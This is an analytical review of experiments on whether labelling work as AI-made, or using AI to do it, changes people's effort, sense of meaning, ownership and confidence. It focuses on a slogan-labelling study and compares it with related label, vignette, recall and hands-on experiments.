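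The researchers left blank the registry field for the smallest effect their study could reliably detect, but it can be calculated from the finished study's standard errors. With both countries together, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.12 points in meaning or 3.9 percentage points in slogans. With the American sample alone, the figures were 0.24 points and 7.8 percentage points. Every estimate in the paper for these two outcomes is smaller than the matching figure. Filling in the field would also have required the researchers to say which effects they thought worth finding. If they had written that a fall of less than 0.2 SD would not matter, the result on meaning would count as evidence that the label is harmless in this respect.

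The plan describes a single rating of meaning after the task, without mentioning a before-and-after change or pooling the countries. Nikolova and colleagues' one significant result on meaning depends on both. Both choices are defensible, since a first rating makes the comparison more precise and combining two near-identical surveys increases statistical power. But other defensible analyses give different results. Analysed country by country, the two outcomes make four tests, and only the Dutch slogan result is significant. If the label had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result among the four would be about 19%.

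Milanova and colleagues also planned identical surveys, to end by 25 March 2025. The Dutch survey ran in April, and the researchers randomly varied its question order, a change they disclose as a departure from the plan. Among Dutch participants who answered in the American order, the label cut slogans by 3.3 points (standard error 2.7), which is not significant. Among those who answered the trust questions first, it cut them by a significant 5.3 points (standard error 2.6). The difference between these two groups is well within chance. Still, with the original question order, there was no significant fall in either country. Combining the American sample with the Dutch participants who had the same order gives a fall of about 2 points, with an interval from −5.8 to +1.9.

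Neither the Brookings summary nor the July 2026 discussion paper includes the planned mediation analysis. It is also absent from the abstract of a second version, which Nikolova and colleagues released through the Global Labor Organization.

### What the two questions measured

The effort question asked for a slogan idea, so the answers also reflect inspiration. This is only a limited problem for the comparison, because random assignment made the two groups about equally inventive and both read the same slogans. People who never think of slogans leave the box empty under either label, which makes an effect harder to detect but doesn't create one. If fewer people had an idea under the AI label, it was probably because they thought about it less, which is close to what the researchers mean by effort.

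Some participants may have thought of a slogan but not submitted it, either because they didn't want to give it to a campaign that seemed to run on software or because they thought it would get lost in the AI's output. That would be a real reaction to the label, and employers might care about it, but it would be reluctance to share, not lower effort.

Nikolova and colleagues report only how long people took over the whole survey. A timer on the last question would have shown whether people under the AI label closed the survey at once or tried for a minute and gave up. The average duration was 123 minutes because some participants left the page open and came back much later, sometimes on another day. Limiting the extreme values and adjusting for duration shrank the label's effect from 3.4 to 2.9 points. Each extra minute went with a 5.2-point higher chance of offering a slogan. But writing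 a slogan takes time, so this adjustment removes part of what it is supposed to explain.

The coding of the answers is another weakness, because the coders may have known which label each participant saw. Most answers were probably easy to classify, but some cannot have been. The introduction to the Dutch survey gave "Drink more water!" as an example of a slogan, and a participant might have typed something very similar. If about a dozen of the AI-label group's rejected answers had counted as slogans, the effect would no longer be significant. Nothing suggests that the researchers favored either result, and they had not predicted a direction. Both panels make the data available for free, so outside coders could repeat the classification without seeing the labels.

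The measure of meaning has a different weakness. The first question asks about a task that participants have not yet done, and the second about one they have just finished. Ratings fell even under the human label, so the second answer probably reflects disappointment with the slogans as well as a judgement about the task. Participants also thought slightly less of the slogans when they believed software had written them, so the label may have lowered task meaning simply because judging weak slogans feels less worthwhile. Nikolova and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people felt AI had made their own part less significant. The missing mediation analysis would have been a first step towards separating the two explanations.

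### Whether the countries differ

The difference between the Dutch and American falls in slogans could be due to chance (p = 0.25), but the estimate is very imprecise. The interval runs from a Dutch effect about 10 points larger than the American one to a Dutch effect nearly 3 points smaller. The data are consistent with an American effect as large as the Dutch one, and also with no American effect. If the label lowered the American share by the pooled 3.4 points, a sample of the same size and weighting as the American one would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

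The Brookings summary is more confident, reporting that the experiment "produced similar effects in both countries". That is fair for meaning but overstated for voluntary effort, where the paper attributes the result mainly to the Dutch sample. The summary also describes the change in meaning the wrong way round, as the first rating minus the second. Like the misprinted "increase", this is a wording error, and the figures agree with the paper.

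### The objection that the effect is small

For task meaning, the objection is hard to answer on the numbers alone. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would have the better change in rating about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The effect on slogans is harder to dismiss. In the image-labelling experiment on Mechanical Turk, telling workers that they were helping cancer researchers raised the share who completed at least one image by 4.4 points, and economists regard that study as good evidence that purpose matters. The 3.4-point fall from a few words about authorship is similar in size, if it is real.

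Nikolova and colleagues accept that their effects are modest but give two reasons they might grow. They cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 5.2% of American working hours in early 2026, so people may not yet have adjusted their idea of what human work is worth. They add in the Brookings summary that small effects could accumulate. The experimental treatment was also very weak. Participants read one line about who wrote three slogans for a campaign in which they had no stake, and most had probably forgotten it by the next day.

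Small effects can add up in two ways. The first requires only that the effect not fade. Imagine an organisation that shows its 100 employees a slogan every week and invites them to suggest a better one. If the AI label lowers the share who respond by 3.4 percentage points each time, the organisation gets about 177 fewer suggestions over a year, although no employee is less motivated in December than in January. In the second, more worrying case, each exposure would leave people a little less willing to contribute than before, so the gap would widen.

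Testing either version would take an experiment that lasts weeks. Researchers would randomly assign people to see AI or human credits on everything they review, invite voluntary contributions each time, and track the gap between the groups. Measuring the same people repeatedly would also reduce the noise that makes a 0.066 SD effect hard to detect. At the end, everyone could review work with no credit at all. If the people who had seen AI credits still contributed less, the labels would have had an effect that outlasted the immediate reaction to seeing them. If the gap closed after the first few weeks, the effect would not be accumulating.

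## Other experiments that change only the credited author

An experiment on slogans about drinking water cannot show how people react to AI labels in general. Researchers have run many other label experiments, but nearly all of them only measure people's opinions of the work. A few also record what people do next. In some of these, people put in more effort when they believed AI was involved, and in others their effort did not change.

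### Lower ratings for AI-labelled work

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran the largest set of rating experiments, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In 16 preregistered experiments, 27,491 participants read poems and short stories credited to either a person or an AI model. Believing that an AI had written the work lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, so a story that would otherwise score 5.0 would get about 4.7.

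Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes how researchers spent roughly two years trying to get readers to rate writing credited to AI as highly as writing credited to people. They switched between verse and prose, replaced human characters with aliens or robots, asked some readers to judge only logic and coherence, and gave some readers articles about how capable machines had become. None of these changes reliably reduced the gap, and readers were just as harsh when the writing was credited to a person who had used AI as a tool. Of the explanations the researchers measured, lower perceived authenticity best accounted for the gap.

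The slogan experiment fits this pattern, since people there also rated the slogans slightly lower when they were labeled as AI-written. But people's ratings of somebody else's work don't capture everything that affects how much effort they put into their own, such as pay, curiosity about how a story ends, or whether their contribution would be of any use. A person who thinks an AI's poem is poor may decide that the project isn't worth their time, or that they can easily write a better one.

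Nikolova and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which 800 people in Britain looked at art posters. Those who believed AI had made the posters said they were less inclined to buy one. The experiment measured only stated intentions, as no money changed hands.

### A short story with two possible authors

For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) recruited 654 Americans in December 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and asked them to give something up. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then the first half of a story described as "representative" of his writing, though GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, had written it. Half of the participants were told nothing more, so they had good reason to believe that Brown was the author. The other half were told that ChatGPT had written the story and saw a picture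 of a robot typing on a laptop.

In the story, a professor who is stuck on his novel gets an email from a student who has used AI for ideas. The text broke off as he began to reply, and participants stated the most they would give to read the ending, both as a share of their 50-cent bonus and as minutes of copying out text, up to six. The researchers then drew an amount at random. Anyone whose maximum was at least that high gave the amount drawn and read the ending, and the others did not get to read it. Under this rule the best strategy is to answer honestly, because people who overstate their maximum may give more than the ending is worth to them, and people who understate it may miss the ending at an amount they would have accepted.

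The label made almost no difference to how much money or work people offered. They offered about 18 cents and 2.3 minutes of work on average, and the two groups differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. Both groups also spent about 160 seconds on the first half of the story, although the AI-label group was about six percentage points less likely to remember a detail from it. Yet the AI-label group rated the identical text 0.28 SD lower on an index of seven quality ratings. The gaps were widest for authenticity and for whether the story deserved to appear in a top literary journal.

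Abel and Johnson conclude that people's stated bias against AI may not affect their behavior. Among the 36.6% of participants who said they would pay more for a human author, those who saw the AI label rated the story 0.5 SD lower than those who did not, but offered about as much money and time.

The experiment was too small to detect the modest drop in offers that the lower ratings would predict, so the result is less paradoxical than it looks. Participants who rated the story one SD higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. If a better opinion of the story caused that difference, a rating drop of 0.28 SD would reduce the offer by about 1.3 cents. The 95% interval for the label's effect runs from a fall of 2.8 cents to a rise of 2.3, so such a drop may well have happened. The fall in slogans in the experiment by Nikolova and colleagues was about 0.08 SD, which this study would probably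 also have missed, so these outcomes do not contradict the slogan result.

### The extra words in the typing task

One later measure in the same experiment does point the other way. The drawn price was one minute of typing, and participants who had offered at least that much read the ending, answered questions about their attitudes to AI and then copied out text for a minute. They owed the minute, but nobody had told them how fast to type, so Abel and Johnson treat the number of words as effort beyond what people had agreed to. They report that the AI-label group typed 19.4% more words. (Their appendix gives 3.3 extra words on an average of 19.2, which is closer to 17%.)

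Only 542 of the 654 participants reached the typing task, which weakens the comparison. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but they stay alike only if the label does not influence who drops out. To reach the task, participants in the AI-label group had to be willing to work for the end of a story credited to ChatGPT. Some may have declined who would have worked for a story credited to Brown, leaving a group that was keener or more tolerant of AI. The two groups offered nearly the same amount of work on average, so roughly equal numbers probably reached the task, but they may still have been different sorts of people.

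About 17% of participants were missing from each group. If those missing from the AI-label group would have typed ten fewer words on average than those who stayed, while those missing from the other group would have typed about as much as the rest of their group, this difference would account for half of the gap. Nobody knows whether this was the case, because the missing participants never typed anything.

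The result also depends on a small number of very fast typists. When Abel and Johnson capped the extreme word counts, the gap shrank to 1.7 words, which is not distinguishable from zero. Nearly a fifth of the typists in the human-label group typed nothing. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the AI label didn't reduce people's effort on a dull task, but poor evidence that it made them work harder.

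### Thinking one could do better

Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, ran eleven short online experiments with 6,801 participants to test whether AI labels change *self-efficacy*, a person's confidence that they can do a task themselves. Participants saw a joke, drawing, poem or story and read that either a generative AI or another survey taker had made it. They then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could have made a better one.

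Confidence was higher under the AI label by 0.27 SD for the joke, 0.49 for the poem, 0.56 for the drawing and 0.67 for the story. Participants rated their confidence that they could improve on the poem, a lesser-known work by Robert Frost, at 3.74 when they thought it came from a machine and 2.91 when they thought it came from someone like themselves.

Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison, in which people judge their own ability against others'. Participants considered AI a weaker writer or artist than a fellow survey taker, so comparing themselves with it was flattering. A test with a factual paragraph about how rain forms supports this explanation. Participants thought AI and the survey taker equally capable of writing it, and the label had no effect on their confidence. In two further experiments, describing an AI as emotionally deep or authentic lowered people's confidence,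 as did describing a human author that way.

Asking people whether they could have written a better joke probably exaggerates the effect, because agreeing may express a low opinion of the joke more than a high opinion of oneself. In one experiment, participants also wrote their own cartoon caption and rated how funny it was, without comparing it to anything. Those who had just seen an AI-labelled caption rated their own 0.22 SD higher, about half the gap on the comparative question.

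This confidence led more people to volunteer. After reading the story, 400 participants heard that they could write one for no extra pay, and 23.5% of the AI-label group said yes, against 14.5% of the human-label group. Nikolova and colleagues describe Abel and Johnson's study as the only earlier experiment on AI labels and effort, but the story experiment is closer to their own because it also invited people to make something without pay. The slogan experiment found a fall of 3.4 percentage points, whereas the story experiment found a rise of 9.

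A rise of 9 points with 200 people in each group has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. In a study of this size, a gap has to be at least 7 or 8 points to reach significance, so the winner's curse is more likely to have inflated this estimate than the slogan result. Reich and Teeny also counted people who agreed to write, not finished stories, and those people could still skip the writing.

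The AI-label group did not write better cartoon captions either. Three assistants who did not know which label each participant had seen rated that group's captions 1.92 out of 7 and the human-label group's 1.98. Such low scores leave little room for a difference to appear, but they don't show that the extra confidence was justified. Teeny told the writer Sachin Waikar that AI-made examples may get people to make an effort without taking them to "a different destination".

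### Competing with a machine

In these experiments, AI was only the supposed author of something people had read or looked at. Economists have also studied people competing against AI for money. Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024), in *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, paid Americans £2 to write a short creative text about either an invention or a future society, and a further £5 if it ranked in the top 10%. One group of 253 people learned that the ranking would include texts by AI chatbots, while a comparison group of 688 competed only against other people.

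Participants who knew they were competing with AI spent longer on the task, 6.67 minutes on average against 5.98, even though strong rivals make the bonus harder to win and so give a person who cares only about money less reason to try. Their texts were not detectably longer, and readers found them no more creative, with an overall difference of 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Women who knew about the AI competition scored about 0.15 points lower than women who did not, an effect the researchers had predicted in their registration, while men scored no differently. The gap among women was not significant when a panel of research assistants did the rating. The data come from 2023, when most people had little idea how well a chatbot could write, so some of the extra minutes may reflect participants' confidence that they could beat one.

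In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a more realistic market with 1,025 participants and much newer AI. In July 2026, 296 people each designed three simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. Buyers, who were other participants, stated what they would pay to play a game, and the designer received that amount. After the first or second game, two-thirds of the designers watched an AI design a game by itself.

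The experiment measured willingness to work by asking designers how much money they would give up to continue, when the alternative was to skip the task and lose the bonus. At the start, they would give up 41 cents on average. Watching the AI changed that amount by 0.001 SD. It lowered their pride in their own games by 0.14 SD, and they offered less to have their games on a public website. The designers therefore felt a little worse about their work but were about as willing to continue, much as Chandler and Kapelner found that effort and reported meaning do not always change together.

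This isn't strictly a label experiment, because the designers saw what the AI had made and could learn from it, and their later games were somewhat more fun and creative. A designer's price for continuing also reflects the bonus they expect, so the pay may have hidden a loss of interest in the work for its own sake.

The same market did include a label experiment on the buyers. Some saw labels showing whether a person or an AI working alone had designed each game, and others did not. AI-designed games fetched 6.8 cents more than human-designed ones without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, and the difference between the two amounts was well within chance. Buyers who saw labels could recall them for 92.8% of the games, so they had noticed the labels. As in Abel and Johnson's experiment, people spending their own money did not spend less because of the AI label.

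The wording of a label may matter as much as whether it mentions AI. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people bid in a live auction for a prize of 100 points. Two players bid against each other in real time, and both paid their final bid, though only the higher bidder won. This resembles a contest of effort, because the loser gets nothing back. The researchers separately varied what participants read about their opponent and whom they actually faced, and told them nothing false.

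The median final price rose by 6.7 points when participants read that their opponent was or might be a human, and fell by 8.8 points when they read that it might be an "AI trained to play optimally". With the plain description "an AI", the price fell by 3.2 points, but the interval includes both zero and a fall as large as the one for the optimal player. The descriptions mainly changed how often people raised their own bid while already in the lead. People may bid less against a strong player out of prudence rather than loss of interest.

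Outside creative work, the meta-analysis *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026) pooled earlier studies and found that people are less motivated when they play against a computer than against a human. Those studies do not settle whether the cause is the computer's strength or the way the game presents it.

### Why the results differ

The table lists only outcomes that reflect effort or willingness to work, since the ratings nearly all go the same way.

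| Study | Task | Incentive | Measure of effort | Effect of the AI label or AI rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolova and colleagues | Judge slogans, then suggest one | None for the suggestion | Share who offered a slogan | Down 3.4 percentage points |
| Abel and Johnson | Read half of a story | The ending, for money or work | Cents and minutes offered, reading time | No detectable change |
| Abel and Johnson | Copy out text for one minute | None for typing faster | Words typed | Up 17–19%, but not significant with extreme values capped |
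| Reich and Teeny | Read a story, then choose whether to write one | None | Share who agreed to write | Up 9 percentage points |
| Bohren and colleagues | Write a creative text | £5 for the top 10% | Minutes spent | Up about 12% |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Design computer games | Buyers' payments | Money given up to keep designing | No detectable change |
| Ferraz and Houf | Bid in an auction | Points won | Final price | Down for an AI "trained to play optimally", no detectable change for "an AI" |

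Pay explains part of the pattern. Where people earned money by doing the creative work, the involvement of AI did not reduce their effort. An AI label might lower the value people get from contributing, but a possible bonus still gives them a reason to continue. The auction is consistent with this despite the lower bids, because bidding less can be the best way to protect one's earnings. If pay does hide the effect, the label should matter most for suggestions and favours that no contract covers, the kind of effort Nikolova and colleagues measured.

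Pay cannot explain why the two experiments with unpaid contributions disagree, however. One possible reason is who benefits. The slogans were for somebody else's campaign, and participants may have thought that a campaign with its own slogan-writing software didn't need their help. The story in Reich and Teeny's experiment was for nobody in particular, so participants had no reason to ask whether it would make a difference and could write it for fun. The people in Abel and Johnson's experiment were readers rather than contributors, and wanted the ending for themselves. Nikolova and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why their result differs from Abel and Johnson's. They measured people's offers of new creative input, whereas Abel and Johnson's participants typed in exchange for something to read.

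The strength of the rival, though a more obvious explanation, doesn't explain the slogan results. People offered slogans less often under the AI label even though they trusted the software less than the professional. The rival's strength may still matter in open contests. The optimal player in the auction discouraged bidding, and *Motives, Gender, and Experience* (2025), a study of 1,677 programmers in online coding contests, describes the known tendency of contestants to try less hard against much abler opponents. The slogan task was not a contest, and nobody compared the participants' ideas with the software's.

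Reich and Teeny's participants, by contrast, had just been asked whether they could write a better story, which is close to a dare. The slogan questionnaire asked only how much people trusted the author to write well. An invitation that follows a dare may attract people who want to prove themselves, and whether they accept would depend on how easy the author seems to beat.

The samples also differ. Reich and Teeny recruited Americans who take many quick surveys for pay, while the fall in slogans came mostly from a Dutch panel whose members are much older. The American slogan estimate is consistent with a rise of up to 5 points, so the results from the two American samples are compatible.

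These differences support the objection that the effect of an AI label depends on the setting, at least for effort. They do not show that the slogan result is a fluke, because no other experiment has combined an unpaid contribution, a public purpose and a human professional as the alternative to AI. But they make the slogan result poor evidence about a typical office, where people earn a salary and managers notice their contributions.

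The direction of the effect may also change over time. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025, and the effect they found depends on people believing that AI is the weaker creator. That belief was still common in July 2026, when Conlon and Schwardmann's amateur designers predicted that their own games would fetch about 9 cents more than the AI's. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game, before playing it.

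## Studies in which people imagine or recall working with AI

Label experiments leave out most of what AI changes in a job, because participants judge somebody else's work and hand none of their own to AI. To study that larger change without introducing AI into a workplace, researchers can ask people to imagine or recall it. The effects people report are usually much larger than the 0.07 SD drop in task meaning that the AI label caused in the slogan experiment. Some of the difference is probably real, and some comes from the method.

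### Why the effects tend to be larger

A *vignette experiment* gives people a short description of a situation and asks what they would feel or do in it. Researchers write versions that differ in one respect, such as whether a colleague or an AI drafts a meeting agenda, and randomly assign people to versions. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), a vignette study of whether people who use AI would still ask colleagues for help, gives practical reasons for the method: experiments in real workplaces can be too expensive or unworkable, and a description can include technology that few firms have yet. Janböcke, Löffler and Hassenzahl (2020), in *Using Experimental Vignettes to Study Early-Stage Automation Adoption*, used vignettes to learn how AI would affect employees before anyone built the systems.

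A *recall study* asks people about something they have actually done. But the researcher does not control who used AI for what, and so cannot make the AI-assisted pieces comparable with the others.

Both methods tend to exaggerate effects. In a vignette of a few sentences, the AI is the most noticeable thing, while someone at work also thinks about deadlines, pay and coworkers. Readers have to guess how they would feel, and if they have never done the job, they probably rely on their general view of AI. They also never see what the AI can do, unlike the game designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. In recall studies, participants choose their own examples and tend to pick memorable ones.

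Small samples add to this through the winner's curse, in which statistically significant effects tend to be overestimates. If an experiment splits 157 people into two equal groups, their averages must differ by about 0.31 SD to reach significance, more than four times the slogan experiment's effect on meaning. With 379 people, the threshold is still 0.20 SD.

### An AI as a colleague

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl's *The "artificial" colleague* (2022) reports one of the earlier experiments of this kind, run before the release of ChatGPT. According to the first author's University of Siegen profile, *Prof. Dr. Shadan Sadeghian*, they asked 104 people in knowledge work, such as programmers and scientists, to judge a fictional scenario about planning a meeting. The participant either prepared the content or did the more routine job of arranging the time and place, and a human colleague or an AI system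 did the rest.

According to Nikolova and colleagues' summary, participants found the work less motivating and less meaningful with the AI than with the human, whichever role they had, and they tended to see the AI as a subordinate or a tool. They also cared about who got which part, and most wanted the tasks they considered important. A sample of 104 is small for an experiment that varies both the partner and the role, and in 2022 few participants can have talked with an AI that could plan anything. Their answers are better evidence of what people expected than of what working with AI is like.

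In *The soul of work* (2024), Sadeghian, Uhde and Hassenzahl compared ways of dividing shift planning for hospital nurses between a person and an AI. Participants found the job more meaningful when they dealt with the AI directly, took part in the decisions and remained accountable for the outcome than when they only monitored an automated system. According to the University of Siegen, people who had the AI as a teammate also felt more responsible for the results and were more satisfied.

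The first experiment compares an AI with a human colleague, and the second compares a closer working relationship with an AI to a more distant one. This may be why they seem to disagree about whether an AI teammate is good for meaning. Both results are consistent with people wanting a real part in the decisions. Because it is hard to give someone responsibility for a shift plan without also giving them a say in it, the 2024 result is better evidence about the whole arrangement than about any one part. It is also discouraging for people whose job is to check an AI's drafts, which is close to the monitoring role. Sadeghian gives the example of journalists who used to write articles and may in future check the accuracy of articles by an AI.

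In *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 employees in information technology, services and healthcare and found that expectations of how AI would affect job satisfaction varied by occupation. Vignette studies that average responses across occupations can hide these differences.

### Prompting and repairing

The vignette experiments closest to the slogan study are in Zhang and Amos's *Artificial intelligence and work meaningfulness* (2026). Nikolova and colleagues describe three experiments, with 157, 166 and 379 Americans. Zhang and Amos first interviewed digital artists, then used the interviews to write descriptions of three ways to make creative work. In the traditional way, a person does everything. In *AI prompting*, the person writes instructions and the AI produces the work. In *AI mending*, the person refines or corrects what the AI has made.

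In all three experiments, people rated the work as less meaningful when the process involved AI than when a person did it alone. They also thought it offered less autonomy and fewer chances to use their skills, and these two ratings statistically explained the lower ratings of meaning. The drop was largest among people who value work for its own rewards more than for pay or status. Nikolova and colleagues describe the responses as stronger than those to their slogans, but caution that the designs differ too much to compare the sizes directly.

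The explanation is plausible and might account for part of the gap in size. Someone who prompts an AI instead of drawing loses most of the decisions and craft. Someone who rates three slogans makes the same judgements whoever wrote them, so an AI label doesn't reduce their autonomy or use of skill. If autonomy and skill matter most, changing how people work should have a much larger effect than changing the label.

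But a vignette in which the AI makes the picture and the person corrects it already describes less autonomy, so a reader who notices this will rate autonomy lower without having felt any loss of it. The same reader, asked about meaning a moment later, will tend to rate that lower too. The statistical explanation therefore shows that people connect meaning with autonomy and skill, but it is weaker evidence that losing them lowers meaning in practice.

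Readers may also overlook what AI adds. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists five sources of meaning, which are autonomy, the development of skills, the wholeness of the task, its significance and a sense of belonging. It argues that AI can threaten some of these and strengthen others, for instance by letting one person do what used to take several specialists. An illustrator who reads about mending will easily imagine losing the drawing work, but probably not the short film she could now make by herself.

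### Remembered creative work

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three recall studies with 651 participants in total. Participants thought of one creative work they had made on their own and one they had made with AI, in random order, and rated each on the same questions. All of them used AI at least twice a week, so the results don't come from people who avoid it.

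The first study had 201 American participants and was not preregistered. The second had 250 British participants and preregistered hypotheses and analyses. The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the work people made alone and the work they made with AI. A negative effect means the rating was lower with AI.

| Rating | Study 1: alone / with AI | Effect (SD) | Study 2: alone / with AI | Effect (SD) |
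|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt authentic while making it | 6.14 / 4.95 | −0.69 | 6.21 / 4.97 | −0.88 |
| The work reflects who I am | 5.77 / 4.45 | −0.71 | 5.43 / 4.15 | −0.70 |
| Positive feelings | 5.49 / 4.56 | −0.58 | 5.47 / 4.56 | −0.66 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.93 / 4.08 | −0.50 | 4.81 / 4.21 | −0.41 |
| Creativity of the work | 5.40 / 4.48 | −0.48 | 5.36 / 4.48 | −0.50 |
| Guilt | 1.48 / 2.16 | +0.42 | 1.41 / 1.84 | +0.35 |
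| Shame | 1.55 / 1.99 | +0.27 | 1.40 / 1.66 | +0.27 |

*Authenticity* here means feeling like oneself, without pretence. The third study, with 200 Americans, found a smaller gap in authenticity, of 0.53 SD (6.15 against 5.30).

These effect sizes are calculated differently from most in this field. Each participant rated both works, so Carson and colleagues divided the average gap by how much the gap varied from person to person. Dividing by the spread of the ratings, as one would for two separate groups, gives about 0.9 SD for authenticity in the first study and 1.1 in the second. By either calculation, the gap is at least about ten times the slogan effect.

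The results for guilt and shame are more modest than the abstract's phrase "existential ick" suggests. In the first study, average scores on a ten-item scale of negative feelings were nearly the same for work done alone (1.76) and with AI (1.85), but the researchers then found a rise in two of the items, guilt and shame. The second study measured both properly and confirmed the rise, along with a rise in disgust. All of these averages were below 2 on a seven-point scale, so a typical participant felt little or no guilt about either piece.

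### Whether less effort explains the gap

People often value a thing more because they worked hard on it, a tendency psychologists call *effort justification*. AI usually saves work, so people might think less of an AI-assisted piece for the same reason they think less of a ready-made cake. In that case, other shortcuts would have the same effect as AI.

Carson and colleagues tested this in the second study, where participants also rated how much effort each work had taken. The average was 5.39 for work done alone and 3.86 for work with AI. When the researchers held perceived effort constant, the gaps in authenticity, positive feelings, connection to the self and perceived uniqueness remained, but the gaps in intrinsic motivation and quality disappeared.

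According to the abstract, the studies "ruled out effort justification". That is fair for authenticity but overstated for motivation, the outcome that matters most for whether people keep creating. After adjustment for how laborious the works seemed, reported intrinsic motivation was about the same for the one made with AI as for the other. This does not show that lower effort caused the lower motivation, because people also work harder on things they want to make. The adjustment may therefore remove a difference in motivation that existed before they started.

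The effort ratings are also rough, so adjusting for them only partly accounts for differences in effort. Those differences could explain some of the remaining gap in authenticity.

The researchers attribute the authenticity gap to people putting less love into work with AI. In the second study, lower ratings of statements like "It contains love" accounted for about 55% of the gap, more than effort, quality, uniqueness or price. The researchers tried to test this directly in the third study by randomly assigning people to dwell on the parts of their own unaided work that they had felt passionate about or the parts they had not. This was the only attempt in the three studies to change how people felt, and it failed. The two groups' ratings of love (5.97 and 5.64) and authenticity (6.19 and 6.10) differed by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

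Carson and colleagues suspect that it is hard to talk people out of loving something they have made, and they note that the authenticity ratings were already near the top of the scale. Both may be true, but the love explanation still rests on a correlation between two positive feelings about the same object.

### Whether people cared less from the start

The most serious doubt is that people may have used AI for works they cared less about. Someone might write a wedding speech alone but use a chatbot to help write a raffle poster. That person would feel less authentic about the poster than about the speech, and remember less love and motivation, even if AI had no effect.

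Carson and colleagues checked whether the two sets of works were similar. In the first study, 59 people in each condition recalled a piece of writing, and about 60 recalled visual art or design. Crafts, hobbies and do-it-yourself projects were the exception, with 20 made alone and 4 with AI in the first study, and 59 and 25 in the second. Most works were unpaid in both conditions. The researchers conclude that the type of work does not drive the effects. But the speech and the poster would both count as unpaid writing, so matching on these categories does little to show that people cared equally about the two works.

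The questions about motivation strengthen the doubt, because they covered why people had made each work, with reasons such as "To grow and learn new things" and "To express my true self". A low score may therefore reflect why someone used AI as much as any effect AI had on them. The unaided work could also come from any point in a person's life, while most AI-assisted works can only be a few years old, so people had more unaided pieces from which to pick a favourite.

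Randomly assigning people to use AI or not would remove the problem, and experiments with set writing tasks do this. Carson and colleagues deliberately used recall instead because they doubted that a task set by a researcher would make anyone feel love or authenticity. Their doubt is reasonable, since few people care much about a ten-minute exercise for a stranger. But as a result, their studies cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of people's reasons for using it.

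### Whether people repeat an opinion about AI

Participants might also report what they think people should feel about AI. Carson and colleagues raise this possibility, and note that Americans and Britons are more sceptical of AI than people in countries such as China or Indonesia. In the second study, participants first had to confirm that they had made works both with and without AI, which gave them a good hint of the comparison to come.

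Some of the answers in that study depended on the order of the questions. The gaps in love, positive feelings and connection to the self were larger when people described their unaided work first, and the gaps in shame and disgust were larger when they described the AI-assisted work first. Question order had no such effect in the first study, and it did not affect authenticity, guilt or intrinsic motivation in either study. Still, where order mattered, the survey itself probably influenced the feelings people reported, along with their memories.

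How much of the work AI did was only weakly related to how authentic people felt. Participants in the second study rated how central AI had been, from almost no role to making nearly all of the work. The correlation with authenticity was only −0.13, which means AI's role explained less than 2% of the variation. Carson and colleagues take this to mean that any use of AI reduces authenticity. The weak correlation is also roughly what one would expect if people were reacting to the idea of having used AI. If the main problem were the loss of decisions and craft, as Zhang and Amos's participants thought, someone who only asked a chatbot for a title should have felt much more authentic than someone who let it write the poem.

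## Experiments in which people do the work with AI

Carson and colleagues could not tell whether AI weakens people's attachment to what they make or whether people save AI for work they care less about. Experiments that give everyone the same task and randomly choose who uses AI rule out the second explanation.

The results are more mixed than the studies of imagined workflows suggest. People who let AI produce the text usually report less psychological ownership and often less confidence in themselves, but some enjoy the task more. How much ownership and confidence they lose seems to depend on which parts of the job they keep.

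### Copying the AI's text or drafting first

Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2026, *Scientific Reports*) compared two ways of using AI with using none. They recruited about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks similar to those in their jobs, according to *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, an article from Yin's university, Penn State. Some wrote without AI, some copied and pasted what the AI wrote, and the rest wrote their own draft and refined it with the AI. Everyone then rated how they felt, did a second task without AI and answered the same questions again. The session took 20 to 30 minutes.

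After the first task, people who had copied reported nearly 20% less ownership than people who had written alone, and nearly 10% less self-efficacy and meaning. People who had drafted first gave about the same ratings as those who had written alone. Lee and colleagues call the meaning measure "work meaningfulness", but participants rated it right after a short exercise, so it is probably closer to task meaning than to work meaning.

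If people who wrote alone rated the task's meaning at about 5 on a seven-point scale, a 10% fall is half a point. The AI label in the slogan experiment lowered task meaning by less than 2%. The samples and questions differ, but copying an AI's text seems to reduce meaning several times as much as reading that an AI wrote somebody else's slogans.

The fall in ownership seems surprisingly small, given that the people who copied had not written the text. Someone who would have rated their ownership at 6 out of 7 for text they wrote themselves would still rate it at almost 5 for text they pasted from an AI.

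The fall in self-efficacy needs more explaining, because the question was about doing the task without AI, and ten minutes of using AI doesn't take away someone's ability to write an email. The AI's text may have given people a high standard to compare themselves with. That would be the reverse of what Reich and Teeny found with jokes and poems, where people thought AI was a weak author and so felt more capable. Or people who wrote for themselves may have gained some confidence from having just done it, which people who copied did not.

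The lower self-efficacy and meaning persisted after the second task, which everyone wrote unaided. Penn State takes this as a sign that going back to unaided work does not easily undo the damage. But the second task came only minutes after the first, so the experiment shows that one unaided task was not enough to restore them. It did not test whether they would recover after a night's sleep.

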